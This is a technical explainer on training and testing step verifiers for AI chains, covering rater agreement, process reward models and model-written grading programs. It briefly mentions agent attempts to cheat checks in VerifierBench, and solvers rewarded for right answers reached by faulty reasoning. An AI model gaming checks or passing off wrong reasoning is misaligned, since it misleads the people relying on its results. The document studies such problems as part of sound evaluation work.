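Written corrections can cost much more than right-or-wrong labels because they take longer to produce. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, crowd workers without a model's help checked about 25 sentences an hour for factual accuracy, or one every 2.4 minutes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, paid programmers wrote critiques of short pieces of code, and the median critique took about 50 minutes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but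 few developers could afford written corrections for thousands of steps. Right-or-wrong labels are the practical choice at scale, and PRM800K, a set of labelled maths solutions, has about 800,000 of them.

Raters who mark only the first error have less to read, but they leave later steps unlabeled. They also need a definition of an error, because agents often take harmless detours. Gan and colleagues defined the first error as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing the task in the remaining actions.

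They then gave each failure one of 16 types. Of the 102 failures, 32 were scrolling loops and eight were forms or edits that the agent never completed. A loop detector would address the first problem, and a check that the agent saved its changes would address the second. But types are harder to agree on than other labels. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent runs, and each matched the benchmark's final label for the type of failure in 60–72% of cases. They matched the final labels for the source of the risk and the resulting harm in 80–88% of cases.

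Pairwise preferences can't measure a verifier's error rates, because the better of two versions may still be wrong. But people score items more consistently side by side than one at a time. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Raters agreed more when they also had a description of a known bug in the code.

### Why raw agreement misleads

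Two raters can agree on most steps just because most steps are correct. If they rate the same 100 steps and each marks five as wrong, they agree on at least 90 steps, even if they mark none of the same steps as wrong.

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: correct** | 92 | 3 |
| **Rater A: wrong** | 3 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 94 of the 100 steps, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them marked as wrong. If each had marked five steps as wrong at random, they would still have agreed about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

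Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If both raters had marked half of the steps wrong and still agreed on 94, it would be 0.88.

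When errors are rare, a few disagreements can make kappa low even for careful raters, so it helps to publish the whole table, or at least the share of one rater's "wrong" marks that the other confirms, which is two in five here. Neither kappa nor this share measures errors that both raters miss.

### How well people agree on agent runs

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts judge 1,302 runs of web agents on whether the agent achieved the goal, risked side effects or repeated actions without making progress. A second expert rated only one agent's runs on one of the five sets of tasks, and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them. The paper doesn't report kappa, but the experts judged 42.3% of that agent's runs on those tasks successful. If both raters passed about that share, they would agree by chance on 51% of runs, which gives a kappa of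 about 0.78.

| What people rated | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Success of web agent runs (Lù and colleagues) | 89.3% | about 0.78, estimated |
| Single steps of tool-using agents (Fan and colleagues) | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| Outcome of browser agent runs (Rosset and colleagues) | 79% | 0.57 |
| How well the agent acted in those runs (Rosset and colleagues) | 73% | 0.45 |

The first two figures are respectable because failures were common in both datasets. In a chain where 98% of steps are correct, 89% agreement would be no better than chance. Rosset and colleagues' raters were contractors who practised on ten runs, and they agreed less on whether an agent had acted well than on whether it had succeeded. Gan and colleagues sent only ambiguous cases to a second reviewer and published no agreement figure, so it's hard to say how many of their 47 corrections another team would confirm.

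Labels with high agreement can also be wrong. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 *AgentRewardBench* runs that the original raters had marked as successful, and the expert rejected eight (27%). In one, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. One person checked this small sample using the team's own guidelines, so the true share of wrong labels could be quite different. A verifier that rejected those eight runs would score worse against the original labels, even if it was right.

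### Repairing a step from its failures

Ratings can also help to improve the chain itself. The clearest example is iterated decomposition, the method that Reppert and colleagues described in 2023:

1. Split the task into a few steps that a model can do.
2. Run the chain on examples with known answers.
3. Compare the results with those answers.
4. For each wrong result, read the inputs and outputs of every step to find where the error began.
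5. Rewrite that step, split it or give it more context, then run the chain again.

One of their tasks was to read a report of a clinical trial and say whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. In the original two-step chain, a small model ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and a larger one, text-davinci-002, answered from the top paragraph alone. On the test set, this chain correctly identified whether a placebo was used in 71% of trials, and correctly described the placebo in 25% of the trials that had one.

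The traces showed that all 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, and that the paragraph ranking was at fault every time. In ten cases, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the answering step did not output that the trial had used one. For a trial of vitamin C, for example, the ranking chose a paragraph about secondary outcomes, while the placebo was described elsewhere in the paper as dextrose in water.

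The developers replaced the single choice of paragraph with two methods. The first checked each paragraph separately for a placebo and combined the answers. The second listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any of them looked like a placebo group. Classification accuracy rose to 98%. The new traces showed that nearly all of the gain came from the first method, since the second kept returning "unclear". For describing the placebo, the developers changed the chain to rank paragraphs by comparing them in pairs and to use several of the best, which raised accuracy to 65%.

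These gains are uncertain, partly because the test set had only 20 descriptions, of which the chain got 5 right before the repair and 13 after. The diagnosis also covered 14 errors, the same number that the original chain made on the 48 test trials, so these may be the same errors. The developers may have analysed them only afterwards, but if they used them to design the repair, the test set was not really held out. A simple keyword search also classified 94% of the trials correctly, though it could describe only 10% of the placebos.

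The second task was to report how well participants in each group of a trial had kept to the treatment. When the developers gave the original answering step the right paragraphs, it reached 77% accuracy, compared with 53% for the whole chain. Choosing paragraphs therefore accounted for just over half of the chain's errors, and the answering step for the rest. A better selection step and some worked examples for the answering step raised the chain's accuracy to 70% on 135 groups. The team then applied the same design to 100 questions about language-processing papers, and accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. This is the best evidence that the repairs generalised, because the developers had worked them out on a different task.

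Text-davinci-002 could take in only about 4,000 tokens, much less than a typical paper. Current models can read a whole paper, so many of these repairs are obsolete. Reppert and colleagues expected models to take over the loop too, and this has partly happened. VERIMAP's planner writes a new plan when a step keeps failing, and Wang and colleagues had Claude trace failed runs to their earliest fault.

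Rosset and colleagues automated more of the loop to improve a verifier. A human expert had written its prompts over three weeks and 32 experiments, checking each version against human labels on 140 runs. The researchers then blanked out the prompts and had Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, write new ones. The rules required automatically reversing any change that made the verifier pass more failed runs.

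The agent finished in about a day, but its verifier's kappa with the human labels levelled off at about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. The expert had drawn general rules from the failures, such as separating nitpicks from critical errors, while the agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fit individual cases. When the agent started from the expert's prompts, it improved on them. Small gains in kappa are weak evidence of improvement, though, because identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. Both the expert and the agent tuned their prompts on the runs that produced these scores, so fresh runs would be a fairer test.

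### Giving raters a model's critique

Checking a step closely for errors takes time, and a model can do some of the searching. McAleese and colleagues tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to point out problems in code. To get code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors aimed for bugs that a model critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. A separate test set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which people had already caught.

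CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote much more thorough reviews than those working alone, and found about as many problems as the model alone. People working alone reported the fewest nonexistent bugs, the model alone reported considerably more, and the two together fell in between. So adding a person to the model mainly removed false alarms. The contractors often deleted the model's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own, which suggests that they usually wouldn't catch a bug the model had missed.

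More thorough critiques also contained more invented bugs. A developer can ask for longer critiques to catch more errors, but raters then have to dismiss more invented bugs. The study didn't establish which balance leads to the best ratings.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so some of the gap may come from the critic picking out worse answers, which is useful in itself, and not from raters noticing more problems.

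Critiques made no significant difference on hard competition problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs would pass the tests and could not run either one. The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs that were difficult to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each and also failed to find the bugs.

Two newer studies tested the same idea on different work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked crowd workers to check sentences from Gemini's answers, and varied what a fact-checking model showed them. They used sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and people were more accurate than it was. Search results and quoted evidence helped raters when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When raters also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. But as the raters gained practice,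 the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

Rosset and colleagues had people judge 106 browser runs unaided, then showed them the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The raters changed 16.6% of their judgments of the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. One rater had accepted a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded normal for UPS, then noticed that no screenshot showed them. Some of the other changes may have been deference to the verifier, which can't be ruled out because there was no independent answer to check them against.

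The raters disagreed on 18 runs, slightly fewer than before, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which rose because the raters marked more runs as failures.

The verifier's measured performance depends on which of the two ratings a developer uses. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.39 before the raters saw its reasoning and 0.63 afterwards. Its apparent false rejection rate fell from 62% to 35%, although none of its verdicts had changed. The later labels may well be more accurate, and they are better for finding steps to repair. But a verifier's error rates should come from ratings that people made before seeing its verdict, or from a separate expert review.

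## Training a verifier on labelled steps

People can't rate every step of a live chain, but a model trained on their ratings can judge new steps in a similar way within seconds. Developers usually build such a verifier by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on examples of the judgments they want. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a finished solution and gives one score, estimating the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model takes the same text and gives a score at the end of each step. Most of the research uses maths problems because a program can check the final answers.

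### Targets, losses and combined scores

During training, each score *r*, a number between 0 and 1, has a target *y*, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

loss = −[*y* ln *r* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*)].

If the model gives a wrong step a score of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. With a score of 0.2, the loss would be only about 0.2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. For an outcome reward model, each solution contributes one term, and the target comes from checking the final answer. For a process reward model, every labelled step contributes a term, so the training data also shows where a solution went wrong.

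A gate can compare a step's score with a cut-off and stop there. Choosing between whole solutions takes a single number for each, and developers usually use the product of the step scores, the lowest of them, or the last one. These can disagree. Suppose a company has $600 million of debt and $400 million of equity, and repays $100 million of the debt in cash. Its new debt-to-equity ratio is 500/400, or 1.25. A process reward model might score three candidate solutions like this:

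| Candidate | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reaches 1.25 in five small steps | 0.90 each | 0.59 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B: reaches 1.25 in three steps | 0.95, 0.80, 0.95 | **0.72** | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C: also takes $100 million off equity and gets 1.67 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.40 | **0.99** |

The product of the step scores selects B, the minimum selects A, and the last step's score selects C, which is wrong. The product favours short solutions, as Ought's cookie problem showed. The minimum doesn't have this bias, but one badly judged step can determine a solution's score. The best way to combine the scores depends on what the training labels meant. C's last step scores well because 500/300 is about 1.67, but its score should have been low if the labels had marked whether everything up to that point was correct, and not just the step itself.

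### Right answers and right reasoning

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained outcome reward models on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second GPT-3 model on the labels. For each test problem, they used this verifier to score 100 new solutions and chose the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

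The verifier helped only when it had many training problems. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose from more than 400 candidates, probably because a bigger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

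Labels based only on the final answer reward any solution that reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is wrong. In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) therefore measured both the share of wrong final answers on GSM8K and the share of right answers whose reasoning contained at least one wrong step. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

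The researchers trained some solvers to imitate human-written solutions and others only to reach correct final answers. They then sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote on the final answer or using a reward model.

| Solver trained on | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
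| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of solver gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but the one trained only on final answers made reasoning errors more often. The choice of reward model seems to have mattered less. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings, since the 4.4% figure would be 0.6% if both raters had to find an error and 8.3% if only one did.

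This was not a strong test of step labels, though, because the process reward model started from the trained outcome reward model and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. Raters had marked a solution's first major mistake, and that step and every later one counted as wrong.

The outcome reward model also behaved much like a step checker. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to recognise good steps more easily than work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

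The reward models' scores also helped identify doubtful answers. When the system with the process reward model left unanswered the 30% of problems where its confidence was lowest, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### PRM800K and the choice of what to label

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected step labels on a much larger scale at OpenAI, using harder problems from the MATH dataset. Raters read solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They were given the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and made progress, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, raters stopped at the first negative step.

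Before starting this phase, each rater labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75%. The researchers kept giving raters test questions during the work and removed those raters whose quality slipped too far. After filtering, the PRM800K dataset covered 75,000 solutions.

The team mostly gave raters solutions that ended in a wrong answer but got high scores from the current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, though 74% of the labelled steps were correct. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the raters, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in made the process unstable and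 didn't improve the results, though it should have helped. Labels from solutions selected this way can't be used to estimate how often the solver makes mistakes.

The final process reward model chose from 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, clearly more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. Using the minimum of the step scores instead of their product, or counting neutral steps as bad, made little difference, giving between 77.4% and 77.8%. On 234 recent questions from school science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

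The outcome reward model's training data in this comparison was all sampled at random and was about ten times as large as the process reward model's. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, changing only the labels. One group used step labels from the large process reward model. A second used the same model's labels for whole solutions, which marked a solution correct only if every step passed. A third used labels from checking the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, presumably because they didn't reward right answers from bad reasoning.

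This is good evidence that a verifier learns more from labels on steps than from labels on whole solutions when both come from the same source. But no people rated the solutions in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether human step labels are worth their extra cost. Lightman and colleagues think their results are consistent with those of Uesato and colleagues, because the trend in their own data suggests that a small number of step labels is about as useful as a large number of outcome labels.

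### Labels from continuations

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human raters with a program. The program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model continue from there several times, and counts how many continuations reach the known correct answer. The step's label is either the share of continuations that succeed (a soft label) or 1 if any succeeds and 0 if none does (a hard label).

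A wrong step can easily get a good label this way. In candidate C above, the second step wrongly cuts equity to $300 million. Suppose the model continues from there eight times. In six continuations, it divides 500 by 300 and answers 1.67. In the other two, it restores equity to $400 million, because repaying debt in cash leaves equity unchanged, and gets the correct answer, 1.25. The soft label for the wrong step is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step.

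Hard labels can be wrong for both correct and incorrect steps. If the model can finish the problem from a correct step only 20% of the time, all eight continuations will fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the hard label will be 0. If it can recover from a wrong step 20% of the time, the hard label will be 1 in about 83% of cases. More continuations make this second error more common. For a wrong step with a 5% chance of recovery, the hard label is 1 about 34% of the time with eight continuations and 96% of the time with 64. These labels measure how likely a particular model is to succeed from that point, which depends on the model and the problem as well as the step.

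Step labels made from sampled continuations are still useful for training a model to pick answers. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step, and trained a process reward model on the hard labels. They used it to choose from 256 solutions per problem by LLaMA2-70B, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. This got 44.5% of the MATH test problems right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, the gap between the two reward models was smaller: the process reward model got 47.0% and the outcome reward model 45.3%.

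### What the Qwen team found

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much harm this noise does. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained three process reward models: one on continuation labels for 860,000 solutions, one on a judge model's labels for the same solutions, and one on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. On the ProcessBench benchmark, which tests whether a model can locate the first error in a solution, the model trained on human labels did best, averaging 57 out of 100, and the model trained on continuation labels did worst, averaging 40.

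When the same models chose the best of eight solutions, the order was reversed. The model trained on continuation labels chose a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. The differences are small, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues had people examine solutions with right answers and found that many contained wrong steps, especially on hard problems. A verifier that correctly rejects these solutions gets a lower score on this test. A developer who measures only how often the chosen answer is right could therefore end up with a verifier that checks steps badly.

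Continuation labels also do worst on solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. In 259 such solutions to hard competition problems, a verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data found the error in about 1%, compared with 28% for one trained on PRM800K.

To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the judge model agreed on where the error was. Only about 40% of the solutions passed this filter, but the model trained on them located errors clearly better than the one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. In a separate experiment, requiring more than one successful continuation before calling a step correct made the verifier worse. This suggests that labelling difficult but correct steps as wrong did more harm than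 labelling wrong steps as correct because a continuation happened to recover.

Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered labels, identified the error in 56% of the 259 solutions. When choosing among eight solutions, it was right 67.6% of the time, slightly more often than a majority vote. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3%, but an outcome reward model of the same size reached 68.9% despite being far worse at locating errors. Step labels may therefore add little when the model only has to pick a finished answer, but they are useful when someone has to know which step to redo.

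The best way to combine step scores also depends on the type of label. With continuation labels, the last step's score worked best, while the product and the minimum worked better with labels from people or the judge. A score learned from continuations already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying these estimates counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In four published process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that the models had largely come to score the answer rather than the steps.

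### Verifiers that reason before judging

The process reward models above produce a score directly. *ScalePRM* (2025) also describes models that write a short explanation before giving a verdict on each step. Any capable model can be prompted to do this, but Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) that the open reasoning models they tried were unreliable without training. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the models' accuracy scores by three or four points. Sometimes the models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or got stuck in loops until they ran out of tokens.

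A small amount of training fixed most of this. The researchers asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept 1,000 of its written checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, that weren't too long and matched the human label on every step. They then fine-tuned several reasoning models on these checks and called the resulting verifiers ThinkPRM. In one example, a step in a solution states that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. ThinkPRM explains that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, then marks the step correct.

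For comparison, the team trained ordinary scoring models on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM was better than these models at locating errors in maths solutions. It was also better at choosing solutions, by 8% on a set of science questions and 4.5% on programming problems, even though it was trained only on maths. Its underlying model could already reason about solutions, so it had less to learn from the labels.

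Each ThinkPRM check uses roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while an ordinary process reward model can score a whole solution in a single pass. The written reasoning lets a reviewer see why the verifier rejected a step, but it isn't always reliable. The filter checked only whether verdicts matched the human labels, so some training examples may contain bad reasoning that led to the right verdict.

### Cheaper labels and a measure of doubt

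Continuing eight times from every step uses a lot of compute. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step without any continuations. Their method, CPMI, looks at how the step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer and to several plausible wrong ones:

label = ln(*p*ᵣ′ / *p*ᵣ) − average of ln(*p*ᵥ′ / *p*ᵥ).

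Here *p*ᵣ is the probability of the right answer, *p*ᵥ is the probability of a wrong one, and the prime marks the value after adding the step. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% and lowers that of each wrong answer from 10% to 5%, the label is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.4. The method then rescales the labels to between 0 and 1.

CPMI cut labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98% compared with running eight continuations per step. A process reward model trained on its labels picked a right answer from eight candidates on 50.4% of the MATH test problems, compared with 45.4% for a model trained on continuation labels. It was hardly better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, scoring a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one 76.5% of the time, compared with 75.9%. The wrong answers are essential to the method, because without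 them this figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The labels were noisy on early steps, when the model is still far from an answer, so Lee and colleagues also tried using continuations for the first step only. Like *Math-Shepherd*, the method needs a known right answer for every training problem.

Continuation labels are also uncertain because of the small number of samples. If the true chance of success from some step is 50%, 16 continuations will typically produce between 6 and 10 successes. Training usually treats the observed share as exact. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a verifier called BetaPRM to predict a whole distribution for the chance of success. Its output has a mean, μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the prediction is more certain. The standard deviation is

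σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

A score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 63. Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the observed number of successes and penalises confident predictions that are wrong.

Li and colleagues tested it on maths problems with images, choosing from 16 solutions and marking down those with many uncertain steps. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary process reward model, depending on the base model. They also used the uncertainty to save compute. The program stopped if the best solution was clearly ahead even after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise it restarted from a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution. This used 17–34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2 points.

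BetaPRM was no better than the ordinary model at detecting wrong steps, so its benefit for a gate is unproven. It estimates uncertainty about whether the solution will reach a correct answer, so if a model nearly always recovers from a certain mistake, BetaPRM could give that mistake a high score with low uncertainty.

### From maths to agent actions

ThinkPRM's results on science and programming show that a verifier can work outside the subject it trained on, but those problems still have answers that a program can check. Agent actions are harder to label. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, it often isn't clear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate this from how the run ends. That estimate is unreliable when most steps in failed runs are correct, as in the BFCL runs that people labelled for *AgentProcessBench*. To continue a run several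 times from the same action, a developer must also restore everything the agent has changed. This is possible with code in a sandbox, but not with an email that the agent has already sent.

Planning puzzles avoid these problems because a program can compute the result of every action. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used 11 kinds of puzzle, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, to label nearly a million actions. An action scores 0 if it is impossible, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the agent will have to backtrack, 0.75 if it is inefficient and 1 if it belongs to an optimal plan. This scale suits agents better than right-or-wrong labels because many of their actions are only wasteful. Adding these labelled actions to PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* produced better verifiers, especially for problems outside maths.

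Raters needed at least 75% agreement to work on PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli also argue that up to a quarter of its labels may therefore be wrong, but most raters may have scored well above that minimum. A puzzle solver's labels are more precise, but no such solver exists for tasks that involve websites or company filings.

For agents in these settings, the labels have to come from people or from another model. In *ToolComp* (2025), raters marked each step of a tool-using agent correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones, and the agent then continued from the corrected version. This gives a verifier examples of both the mistake and its repair, but someone has to follow every task from start to finish. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a verifier for agents that search for information, used QwQ-32B to label the steps. When the researchers labelled 50 runs, they agreed with the model on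 84% of steps. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which covers writing software tests, people corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels (about 10%).

Error rates like these can make the training data unreliable for a chain that rarely goes wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and the labelling model mislabels 10% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones. It will mark 45 wrong steps and 95 correct ones as wrong, so about two-thirds of its "wrong" labels will be mistakes. For something like the filing pipeline, a developer could have a model label all the steps, then have people recheck every step it marked wrong and a random sample of the rest. In this example, they would recheck 140 marked steps plus the sample, instead of reading all 1,000, and could use the sample to roughly estimate how many errors the model had missed.

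## Building a verifier without training: programs, prompts and rubrics

A developer with few or no labelled steps can still build a verifier from ordinary code, the chain's source documents, or a prompted model. It makes sense to try them in that order. Code gives the same result every time, and anyone can read exactly what it tests. Checking a step against a source usually requires a model to read the source, but the evidence comes from outside the chain. A prompted model can assess almost anything, but its reliability is unknown until someone compares its judgments with human ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, another guide for developers, also recommends using code where possible, models where necessary, and people mainly to check the other two.

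| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The output has the required fields in the right format | Whether the values are right |
| Recomputed sum or ratio | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs are right |
| Software tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and requirements nobody tested |
| Proof checker | The proof follows from its axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant |
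| Comparison with a source | The source supports the claim, if the model read it correctly | Whether the source is right |
| Prompted judge | A model found no fault by the standard in its prompt | Anything the prompt left out or the model misjudged |

In the filing pipeline, last year's debt figure would pass a schema check because it is a number in the right field.

Programs also reject correct answers written in a form their developers didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. For instance, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after a researcher at Anthropic found this and other faults and the agent ran in a less restrictive setup. The guide also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes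 that the developer didn't think of.

### Programs that models write

Writing a separate program for every task is slow, so developers increasingly have models do it, as VERIMAP's planner does for each subtask. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing records in an app or fixing software. For each task, an agent received the task and its environment, but no solution, and wrote a program to pass or fail any attempt. The researchers then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden attempts, including correct solutions in several forms, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat the check.

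All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The best overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that rejected 95% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of valid ones. Across all the models, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions. On average, they accepted 79% of valid solutions on tool calls, where there are few ways to be right, but 40% on software fixes and 28% on tasks that change records.

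Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In the detailed records for nine of the models, such programs produced 88–96% of each model's false rejections. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allowed. In a shopping task, its program had to recognise three office items, but its keyword list didn't include headphones.

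A program like this can look safe if a developer measures only false acceptance. On the tasks that change records, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed none of the attempts to cheat, but passed only 23% of the valid solutions.

The agents had tested their programs before submitting them, so Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty ones to find out why the testing hadn't helped. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that shared its own mistaken assumption. For the other eight, it submitted the program even though no correct solution had ever passed. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

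Testing a program on one known correct solution would show whether it rejects everything, but not whether it passes too much. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, describe 603 model-written programs for office tasks at the data company Scale AI, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The team then corrupted the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with so many other items that the score fell by at most 10.7%. The authors recommend making each key fact a separate condition that must hold regardless of the average score.

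Before using a program to accept or reject outputs, a developer should test it on a correct output, a correct output in a different form, and a copy of the first with one serious error. This is harder when a model writes a new check for every subtask, because nobody has a correct output yet. This may partly explain why VERIMAP's checks rejected 16 of 30 correct programs.

Long-established programs need testing too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original materials. They dropped 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark for coding agents, because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

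### Checks against sources

For research tasks, Anthropic separates groundedness (whether the sources support each claim) from coverage (whether the answer includes the key facts). A groundedness check on the credit report would detect an invented explanation for rising costs, but only a coverage check would detect that the report omits a large loan due next year.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) adds a groundedness check after every step in answering questions that need facts from several documents. The answering model writes one fact at a time, as two entities and the relation between them, such as a film, "directed by" and a person. A verifier compares each fact with ten passages before the model continues. If the passages don't support the fact, the verifier identifies the type of error, explains it and suggests a correction. The model then gets up to three retries.

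The verifier is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples that the team produced with a larger model, so it is not purely prompted. Across five answering models, accuracy averaged 76.7% without checks, 75.2% when each model checked its own steps, and 85.6% with the trained verifier. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, self-checking lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 77.5%, while checking by its fine-tuned copy raised it to 86.3%. Training therefore seems to have mattered more here than using a different or larger model to check the steps.

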